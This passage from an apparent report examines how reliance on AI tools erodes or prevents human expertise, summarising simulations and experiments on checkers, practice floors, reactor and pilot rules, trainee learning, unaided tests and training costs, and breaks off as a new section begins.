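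A manager who watches output may notice the loss of skill too late. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In its main projection, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 per cent by 2035, but by then its capacity for work that the AI cannot do has fallen by 41 per cent. The dates depend on an assumed path of adoption and on how fast AI absorbs senior staff's knowledge, a rate for which Catrinescu has no measurements. It is more believable that this capacity would fall before output does, because a firm can keep producing well for years with experts it is no longer replacing.

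### Better checkers and weaker fallbacks

An employer that plans far ahead and bears the full cost of its mistakes may still keep little skill. Gan and Gan's simulation, the source of the earlier d′ example, compares organisations that differ only in how informative their automated checker is. Each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from errors it misses. The checker is unavailable 20 per cent of the time.

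| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 per cent when it first fails after working for a long time. People without relevant training would catch 12.6 per cent, so the staff have lost most of their advantage over novices.

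Singh and colleagues' firm values skill only as a fallback, but in this simulation skilled staff also catch errors that a working checker misses. A better checker leaves fewer of these errors to catch, so practice is less worthwhile. Gan and Gan show that skill and a better checker can instead increase each other's value if the checker is weak and staff may raise very few false alarms.

Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. During outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other. If errors do the same harm whenever they occur, the organisation with the best checker has made a good choice. But the calculation assumes errors are no more common during outages than at other times. A software update that disables the checker might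 also introduce faults, in which case the organisation has kept too little skill even by its own standard.

The incentive to train also depends on the timing of outages. If outages occurred at random, a first unit of skill would reduce the organisation's expected harm by 2.46, whether or not the checker was working. In the simulation, outages are rare but long, so the same unit reduces expected harm by 1.98 while the checker works and by 4.38 once it has failed. The incentive is therefore weakest during the long periods between outages, when training would do most to prepare staff for the next one.

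A firm has a separate reason to keep too little skill when clients or the public bear part of the harm from its errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

These two causes call for different remedies. Making the firm liable for all the harm could raise detection from 23 to 50 per cent, but it would not change detection at the organisation with the best checker, which already bears all of its harm. If that organisation's detection rate of 21.5 per cent is unacceptable, someone has to set a minimum. In the simulation, requiring staff to be able to catch half the errors during any outage would cost this organisation about 15 per cent more and would add no cost for the other two. The reserve calculation described earlier starts from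 such a minimum.

### Adoption that is hard to reverse

Unlike the decision-makers discussed so far, the people in two models from late 2026 do not foresee the loss of skill. They compare what their peers earn with and without AI, and tend to copy whoever earns more. Those who use AI lose skill, which makes working without AI less attractive, so adoption and skill loss reinforce each other.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) also models an opposing force, in which AI-assisted work becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use similar tools. If skill loss is the stronger force, a population can settle into either low adoption with high skill or high adoption with low skill. In a simplified version of the model, an expert's unaided work is worth 1. As the value of AI-assisted work slowly rises, most people switch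 to AI when it reaches about 0.93. If the value then falls, they do not switch back until it is down to about 0.33. This lock-in does not arise if the loss of originality is the stronger force and the value of AI-assisted work declines steadily with adoption.

The simplified version assigns everyone the average skill. When people keep the same way of working for a long time, those who work unaided stay expert and remain worth copying. This weakens the lock-in, but the population may then split into experts and people who depend on AI.

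*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds that whether people can return to unaided work depends on how fast they relearn their skills, regardless of how fast they forget them. Someone who gives up AI has little skill and earns little at first, so others copy her only if she recovers before going back to the tool. In one set of simulations, AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and few people use AI, until a temporary price cut raises the value to 1.2. If people reconsider their choice weekly and the cut lasts longer than about 16 weeks, most of them still depend on AI after the value returns to 0.6. They keep producing 0.6, although each could eventually produce close to 1 unaided.

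Skills in that example adapt over about five weeks, much faster than the Finnish accountants recovered theirs, so the 16 weeks is not a forecast. Real firms can also plan, unlike these imitators. But the accountants' employer faced the same kind of exit cost when it gave up its software.

Who still has the skill also affects whether a population can return to working without AI. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill held by people who work without AI has about three times as much influence on a return as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill is still eroding. An organisation that wants to be able to abandon a tool may therefore do better to keep a few people working without it than to rely on the skill its users retain.

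### When letting a skill go is efficient

In Caosun and Aral's model, losing skill can also be worthwhile. If the tool's benefit in the earlier example were 1.5 instead of 1, the worker would choose to do 37.5 per cent of her work with AI. She would lose more than a third of her unaided skill, but her output would settle about 5 per cent above its level without AI. At her discount rate, any benefit above 1.25 makes her more productive in the long run. These results assume that the tool never fails, so they apply best to reliable tools.

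A less reliable tool may also be acceptable if the organisation has one of the alternatives to a reserve described earlier, such as postponing decisions until the tool is working again. Paying staff to practise would then duplicate that protection.

The efficient choice can differ from task to task. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who faces routine tasks, tasks that build skill and novel tasks that only a highly skilled person can solve. A low-skilled worker earns 5 points more by delegating a routine or skill-building task to AI than by doing it herself. But doing a skill-building task herself gives her a 30 per cent chance of becoming highly skilled, compared with 5 per cent for a routine task. She therefore does best to delegate the routine tasks and keep the others.

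The numbers are invented, and the result depends on a highly skilled person earning 100 points on novel tasks while the AI earns 1. If AI became good at those tasks too, she would have less reason to give up 5 points today for the chance to solve them later.

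## Keeping retained skills in practice

Once an organisation has decided which skill to keep and at what level, its staff have to keep practising it, even though the tool would usually do the work faster. The simplest method is to take the tool away for a while. An organisation can also make experts commit to an answer before they see the tool's, or have them rehearse what they would do if the tool failed. These methods exercise different abilities, and some put patients or clients at more risk than others.

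### Working without the tool

A department can switch its tool off on set days. Staff then do the whole job themselves, which exercises the widest range of skills. This option also has the greatest drawbacks, because the work takes longer and every case loses the tool's help. The evidence is mixed. The Polish and Japanese doctors all did some colonoscopies without the software, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Whatever caused the Polish decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

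Tool-free days also leave the mix of cases to chance. An organisation can instead set a practice floor, which is a required minimum of recent unaided work that includes a set number of cases of each important kind. This preserves only the skills those cases exercise, and someone has to select the cases and keep records. The evidence for practice floors is indirect. Gan and Gan cite two studies that link recent flying to manual skill, including Haslbeck and Hörmann's study of airline pilots. But they caution that this evidence doesn't establish whether changing the amount of practice changes later unaided performance. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways.

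Rotation can protect either skill or attention. If experts take turns at a clinic or desk that doesn't use the tool, they all keep some practice, but there are more handovers. Moving people off a monitoring screen before they tire protects their attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss rotation for this second purpose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop looking closely at what they approve, but their position paper does not test rotation. Rotating people from one screen to another addresses only fatigue, because a well-rested reviewer who never works unaided can still lose skill.

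Lambiotte's model suggests that a small permanent group working without AI could replace rotation. But such a group couldn't help a doctor who is alone with a patient when the tool fails.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

A radiologist can record what she sees on a scan, and how sure she is, before the software shows its marks. She then compares the two and signs a final report. This keeps her in practice at searching the image and forming her own view, and the patient still gets the tool's help. It takes some extra time on each case, and it does not prepare her to work a full day without the tool or to make a final decision with nothing to check it against.

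Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Warning people about this is not enough. Gan and Gan cite a review in which training and instructions failed to prevent automation bias, even among experts.

The evidence that making a judgement before consulting AI preserves skill comes from students and office workers. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students had to generate ideas before consulting a language model. They did no better at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without AI.

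In one experiment, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them had on-screen controls that prompted them to set goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better first briefs, and better second briefs after the controls were removed. They also seemed to remember the topics better three days later. However, they found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. Because everyone used AI for both briefs, the experiment does not show what happens to unaided skill. It suggests that people may dislike a method that improves their work, so they might soon drop it if it were voluntary.

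People can also learn from seeing the tool's answer. In another study that Kewenig and colleagues review, people who saw good AI-written examples while practising cover letters put in less effort but wrote better letters unaided afterwards. So an expert who has committed to her own answer should still study the tool's, especially where the two differ.

### Rehearsing failures

Simulated failures let experts practise noticing that a tool has gone wrong and taking over from it. Tool-free days give little practice at this because everyone knows from the start that the tool is off. A hospital could give radiologists archived scans with false or missing AI marks, and a law firm could give lawyers search results with the decisive case removed. These exercises put no patient or client at risk, but someone has to build realistic cases, and staff have to leave their ordinary work to do them.

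Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice (repeated practice with a clear goal and feedback) produced better results for specific skills than ordinary clinical training. They add that an organisation would have to check for each task whether such exercises cover the range of cases that routine work provides.

Exercises also have to be the right difficulty. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a driving assistant that estimates how much its help would improve a learner's performance in each situation. If help would make little difference, the situation is probably too easy or too hard to learn from. The assistant steers the learner towards situations where help would make a large difference, and helps less once she is there.

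In a test of the method, 60 learners practised racing and parallel parking in a simulator. Those who used it improved their unaided skill by up to seven times as much as with a standard assistant, and had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The participants were learning, so the experiment does not show that the method would preserve an expert's skill. But a hospital could use the same idea to choose practice cases. Radiologists would probably learn more from a scan they tend to misread alone but get right with the tool than from another obviously healthy one.

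### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

US federal regulations require operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to stay active (eCFR, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, text of July 2026). That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 per cent of a full-time quarter. A shift counts only if the operator holds a position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague is not enough.

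Before returning, an operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision in the position she will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. The plant must also certify that her qualifications are current.

Shifts alone would prepare reactor operators poorly for emergencies, because the reactor may run steadily through every shift. So operators also take an operating test every year, and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years. The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults to practise, on a simulator if necessary. Every year operators rehearse a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years they rehearse the malfunction of an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction. A plant can replace the list with an approved programme based on an analysis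 of the job.

Gan and Gan, citing the 2026 regulations, report a simpler rule for US airline pilots, who must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they are to fly. A pilot can meet this minimum without navigating by radio beacons, a task that gave pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study more trouble than hand-flying.

Under the nuclear rule, an operator's shift counts toward the minimum even if automatic systems control the reactor throughout, so the rule does not strictly require unaided work. If a hospital copied the rule word for word, radiologists could meet their minimum by reading scans with the AI switched on.

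The nuclear rules may soon change. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules, including more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. What appears to be the same proposal would amend Part 55, among other regulations, according to Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version. The changes Hale lists are too general to show whether the shift minimum would stay the same.

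### Encouraging manual flight without counting it

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in pilots' manual handling errors. As Gan and Gan recount, the agency encouraged airlines to include manual flight in training and ordinary flights, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group of government and industry representatives also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

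In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, reported that it lacked a procedure for making sure that pilots who learn to manage automated systems also keep up their manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting the additional practice it had recommended three years earlier.

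The FAA has since issued another notice, SAFO 17007, which also recommends more manual flying when the workload is low, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). Unless airlines record how much pilots fly manually, it is hard to know whether they follow the recommendation. Hospitals and law firms should find such records easier to keep, because their software can log which cases an expert judged before seeing its output.

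### How much practice might be enough

No field study has established how much unaided work experts need to keep their skill at a given level. Park and colleagues simulated 100 workers whose unaided skill started at about 0.8, where 1 is full competence. The workers could delegate tasks to an AI system with a capability of 0.9. In some versions, they had to do a fixed share of their tasks without it.

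| Share of tasks that the rule reserves for unaided work | Simulated skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In Park and colleagues' simulation, workers under the 20 per cent rule lose about 62 per cent of the skill they started with. They emphasise that this rule preserves 92 per cent more skill than no rule, but workers with no rule lose almost all their skill. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps workers' skill above 0.5, which the paper treats as the threshold for resilience.

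The result depends mainly on how fast people learn and forget. Apart from a small term that allows some learning from near zero, the model's equation for skill is:

Change in skill = α × skill × (1 − skill) × share done unaided − β × skill × share delegated

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. Skill holds steady when the learning and forgetting terms are equal. With the paper's baseline values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, workers would have to do 75 per cent of their tasks unaided to keep their skill at 0.8. If they forgot a tenth as fast, about 23 per cent would be enough.

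Neither speed is known for radiologists or lawyers. Park and colleagues do estimate forgetting rates from real studies, including the Polish one, but they attribute the whole fall in adenoma detection to lost skill, which the Polish study cannot establish.

Skill also falls because of the assumptions that workers delegate more as they fall further behind the AI and as their colleagues delegate more, that newcomers arrive with only the group's average skill, and that nobody learns anything from work done with AI. The AI is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, which gives workers a little extra practice.

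The model also assumes that all unaided tasks are equally instructive, regardless of difficulty or feedback. A well-designed programme might therefore need less practice than the table suggests. Still, the simulation suggests that a small practice floor may slow the loss of skill without stopping it, so an organisation that chooses 10 per cent should test whether it is enough.

### A schedule for radiologists or lawyers

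A team could combine several of these methods. The schedule below is for a radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a quarter and a lawyer who writes research memos. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Radiologist | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first, every quarter | 200 current mammograms, with her findings recorded before the AI's marks appear | Three research questions, with her own search completed before she opens the AI tool |
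| Simulated failure, every quarter | 40 archived mammograms, some with false or missing AI marks | One list of search results from which a colleague has removed the decisive case |
| Test, every year | 200 new archived mammograms without AI, half of them with cancer | Two problems without AI, for which other lawyers have agreed on the essential decisions |
| Return after falling short | 100 mammograms that a colleague also reads independently | Two memos that a colleague checks with a separate search |

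The radiologist judges first on a tenth of her cases. If recording her findings takes an extra minute each time, this adds three hours and 20 minutes a quarter, on top of the time for the exercises and the test. The hospital can base the test's pass mark on the unaided ability it needs, including any reserve. A radiologist who reads enough mammograms but fails the test should also go through the supervised return.

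The lawyer's programme is harder to score because two problems are too few to give a reliable percentage. They can still reveal a serious weakness, such as never following the citations in a leading decision. The firm might have to absorb some of the cost, since a client who pays by the hour could object to being billed for practice exercises.

### How such a schedule can fail

Experts who choose their own practice cases will be tempted to choose easy ones. Even a random selection may contain too few difficult cases. At the cancer rate found at the London screening sites, 200 random mammograms would contain fewer than two cancers on average. The schedule includes archived cases because the radiologist would otherwise get almost no practice at finding tumours.

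Experts can also repeat the same mistake if nobody tells them about it. Comparing each judgement with the tool's gives them quick feedback, but they may learn the tool's errors, which is called mis-skilling. For radiologists, biopsy results and later scans are better feedback, but they arrive long after the radiologist has forgotten the case. Practising on archived mammograms avoids this delay because the outcomes are already known. A lawyer may never find out that she missed a relevant decision unless a colleague searches separately.

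An organisation may count hours of practice instead of measuring ability. Gan and Gan warn that neither course hours nor required clicks show that people have learned anything. A radiologist in a hurry could enter "normal" 200 times and wait for the AI's marks, so the hospital should score her first judgements as well as her final reports. It should also be careful about counting supervision as practice. Part 55 of the eCFR gives senior reactor operators credit for the listed exercises when they direct others at the controls. That makes sense because directing is part of their job, but a senior radiologist gets little practice at finding tumours by supervising juniors' readings.

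Unaided work can also harm patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 80 have cancer, and that its radiologists find 90 per cent of the cancers with AI and 80 per cent without it. If they read a tenth of the mammograms without AI, that group would include about eight women with cancer, and the hospital would expect to miss 0.8 more cancers a year. Radiologists could avoid most of this harm by judging each scan themselves, then viewing the AI's marks before signing the report. Some harm would remain, because a radiologist who has already decided that a scan is normal may dismiss a correct mark.

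Archived cases carry no such risk, so a hospital should use them for any skill they can exercise. They cannot replace work with patients for a skill such as steering a colonoscope while searching for growths. For such skills, the software could run silently while the doctor inspects a section of the bowel, then show her anything she missed before she moves on.

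## Training people who start their careers with AI

A practice schedule can preserve a skill only if the person once had it, and a newcomer who has used AI since her first week may never have acquired it. An expert's decline can show up in her own results, but a newcomer has no earlier score for comparison, so detecting never-skilling requires comparing newcomers with a fixed standard or with people who learned without the tool.

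### What routine work used to teach

Employers gave beginners routine work because it needed doing, and the beginners learned from it. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes this process in law firms, where a junior lawyer drafts a memo, a senior colleague marks it up extensively, and the junior revises it. If an AI system writes the first draft, the corrections address the system's reasoning instead of the junior's, and she learns less about her own mistakes.

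A tool can also remove practice without taking over the beginner's tasks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes how this happened when hospitals introduced surgical robots. The expert surgeon controlled the operation from a console and needed less help from trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees developed their own.

### Engineers learning a new library

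In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how an AI assistant affects learning on the job. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

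The engineers who used the AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is an important skill to learn because people need it to check code that an AI system has written.

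More than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior. Engineers without AI did better at every level of experience, so experienced people may have the same problem as newcomers when they learn something new.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| What the engineers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
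|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

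The engineers who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves scored about as well as or better than those without AI. Those who relied on the AI for debugging learned least and were the slowest. However, the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the table suggests what to teach trainees but does not prove that teaching it would help.

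### Pupils with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by assigning different tools at random. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or with neither.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with the AI tutor solved 127 per cent more. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent worse than pupils who had practised alone, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

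Both tools used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how the plain chatbot helped pupils. The tutor prevented that harm but didn't improve learning. Its pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils working alone, yet learned no more than they did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools worked well.

### People who give up sooner

Newcomers also need to persist with problems they can't solve right away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 adults in total. One is the reading-comprehension experiment described earlier, and the other two used fractions. Some participants could ask an assistant based on GPT-5 for the answers to the first 11 or 12 problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone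 three more problems.

In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of those last problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could solve three without knowing any fractions. The second experiment screened everyone with a short unaided test beforehand. The gap in correct answers was smaller (71 against 77 per cent), and the gap in skipping (10 against 7 per cent) could have been due to chance.

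The difference in correct answers was 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.42 in the reading experiment. For fractions, 0.20 is the better estimate. This effect is small, but the participants had used the assistant for only a few minutes.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who mainly asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

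These adults had learned fractions years earlier, so the experiments do not show never-skilling. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not discover what they can do. If a trainee reacts the same way, she may avoid the difficult work she most needs to learn from. But the participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers tested them immediately. A trainee with a career at stake might try harder, and the effect might disappear by the next day.

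### Skills that people keep without the tool

Some people do learn from AI and keep what they have learned. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. When technical faults interrupted the assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they first got it.

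The agents may have learned because they saw a good reply to a real customer, decided whether to use it and soon met a similar question. A pupil who copies the solution to one equation learns much less that will help with the next. Answering familiar questions quickly is also an easier test than an exam. The outages do not show whether the agents could have handled a problem that the assistant would have got wrong.

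Professionals do not all benefit equally from AI. Autor et al. (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a three-month experiment that gave some lawyers a tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims. Yao reports that on a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either poorly or well, so an average can hide the trainees who need help. Autor and colleagues interpret this as some juniors learning faster with the tool while others let it replace their learning.

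In a law-school experiment, students who had used AI to synthesise legal material did better than other students on a later task that everyone did without AI. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than many real assignments and that the effects of relying on AI for years are still unknown.

### What competitive programmers' records show

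Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for signs that AI use might leave in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after an error.

Some users also took part in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and hold supervised finals. Among users who did not appear in either contest's records, those with traces one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. Among the contestants, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

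Contestants who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived showed the opposite pattern at the ICPC finals. The more their practice had shifted towards the AI-like style, the better their teams did without AI. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice, so the finalists mostly use it to practise more effectively.

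This is plausible, but a programmer who is improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt, and would probably do well at the finals with or without AI. The shift in practice style also did not coincide neatly with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI helped the finalists. It does show that people whose skills are developing very differently can have similar practice records.

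Chess is a clearer example of computers helping people learn. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mainly among weaker players. The computer took the opponent's place, so the player still had to think about every move.

### When to let trainees use the tool

These studies suggest that trainees should attempt a task before they get help. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues measured what share of the time people spent reasoning alone before asking for a hint. People with a larger share gained more skill, while the number of hints made no clear difference once the researchers had adjusted for this share and for initial ability. People who are improving may be more willing to work alone, so working alone may not have caused the gains.

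A supervisor could let a trainee use AI for each step of the work once she can do that step without it. A junior lawyer, for example, would run her own searches until she could reliably find the important decisions, then use the AI tool for searching while still writing her own analysis. The firm would lose less of the tool's benefit than if it banned the tool for a year, and she could still use it for steps the firm has decided nobody needs to learn.

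In Catrinescu's model, by contrast, juniors become experts only by practising work that AI cannot do, and this work becomes scarcer as AI improves. Firms therefore have to give juniors some of their hardest work to do without help, and hold them responsible for it. In the model, a junior with 60 per cent of the skill a task requires produces work worth 60 per cent of a senior's, so the firm has to accept lower quality while she trains.

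The proposal rests on the assumption that practising routine tasks does not help people learn difficult ones, but Cline's account of legal training suggests that it does. A sensible compromise is to have juniors do enough routine work by hand to understand it, then move them to difficult cases earlier than firms used to. A senior colleague should check their work on those cases so that clients do not receive work at 60 per cent of the usual quality.

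### Hints or full answers

Hints are a safer default than answers for trainees. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the tool that gave answers harmed learning, but the one that gave only hints did not. A hint-only tool will achieve little, though, if trainees can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. Supervisors also have to give them enough time, because someone with a deadline in an hour will look for the answer.

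A trainee can make her own attempt first, as an expert can judge first, and then learn from the AI's full answer. She can also ask questions about it, as the engineers with the highest quiz scores did about code the AI had written. Full answers also suit work like customer support, where a good example is easy to recognise and reuse.

Answers that appear before anyone asks are riskier. Catrinescu describes experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) with questions designed so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one, refusals to judge, such as "I don't know", fell from 35 per cent of responses without AI to 1 per cent when advice appeared automatically. Nobody has tested whether the same happens when the advice is usually right. Still, a trainee needs to notice when she does not know something, so a training version of a tool should give advice only when she asks.

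### Unaided checkpoints

Like established experts, trainees need regular, supervised tests without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent still did so after an explicit warning. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

One kind of test uses the trainee's own work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short program themselves and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, they found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and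 engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

A law firm could do the same with a junior lawyer's memo, for example by reversing the holding of one decision and removing a condition from another. If she misses both changes, she probably did not understand the memo she handed in. The test takes minutes and needs no question bank, but it covers only the subject of that memo. The firm would still need to test her occasionally by having her write a memo from scratch.

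Trainees should know about the checkpoints from the start. Yao notes that contests without AI may only separate people who would have practised properly anyway from those who would not, but people may also practise because they know a contest is coming. If so, announcing a test could improve learning before anyone takes it. Yao's data cannot distinguish these explanations, but announcing a test takes almost no effort.

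An organisation that still has people who trained without AI should also give them the tests now. Newcomers have no scores of their own from before they used AI, so the organisation can compare their results with this group's, from the same stage of training if possible.

### Explaining the work on video

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to explain their work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made this a rule for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the rule was introduced because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and the organisers do not want speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

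Authors may use AI to write papers, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose substantive use. Each author may submit at most five papers, under her own name. Every paper needs a video, usually of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* requires an author to appear on screen and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help make the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

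The rule tests whether authors understand their paper, which a correct proof no longer guarantees, but a recorded talk is a fairly weak test. An author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Only one author has to appear, so a doctoral student listed second might understand very little of the paper. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee calls its policies experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the policies work.

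An employer can set a better test because it has far fewer people to examine. A supervisor could ask a junior doctor why she changed a patient's medicine, or what she would have done if a test result had been different. Ten minutes of such questions would expose a trainee who had memorised an explanation. But a trainee may be able to explain a diagnosis she could not have reached alone, so these questions should only supplement unaided work.

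### Who should pay for training

This training costs money, and employers are hiring fewer of the people who need it. Catrinescu cites American payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations since late 2022. Experienced workers in the same jobs had no comparable gap. AI may not be the only cause, and the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to the economic cycle. Some employers are increasing entry-level hiring. IBM said it would triple its own in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

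Becker argues that trainees should pay for portable skills by accepting lower wages. That cannot work if the junior job no longer exists, because there is no wage to reduce. Unpaid training would restrict the professions to people with savings or wealthy parents. Catrinescu also estimates that workers themselves financed 93 per cent of the cost of building the expertise that AI now supplies. This estimate comes from a model, and who paid in the past does not settle who should pay now, but it is a reason not to make newcomers pay the whole cost again.

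An employer should pay to teach what is useful only to itself, such as knowledge of its own systems and clients. Employers that hire experienced people should share the cost of teaching portable skills, because otherwise each can save money by leaving the training to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a junior lawyer costs a firm $60,000. Once trained, she is worth $80,000 more than her wages to whichever firm employs her. If she has an even chance of leaving as soon as she is trained, her first firm can expect only $40,000, so it will not train her, although the profession as a whole would gain $20,000. A grant of $25,000, paid from a levy on every firm that employs experienced lawyers, would make the training worthwhile for the firm.

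The grant should depend on whether trainees pass tests without AI help. If it depended only on how many juniors a firm employed, the firm could collect it for people who merely forward an AI system's drafts. The state also has good reason to pay part of the cost in professions where a shortage of skill would harm the public most, such as medicine.

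## Recognising cases the system cannot handle reliably

An expert with good unaided skills still has to notice when a case calls for those skills. Most cases fall within a system's reliable range, the kinds of case it has handled well enough in tests. Edge cases, which are unusual cases at or beyond the limit of that range, seldom look different on the screen. The system usually answers them in the same format and confident tone as any other case.

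### Why difficulty is a poor guide

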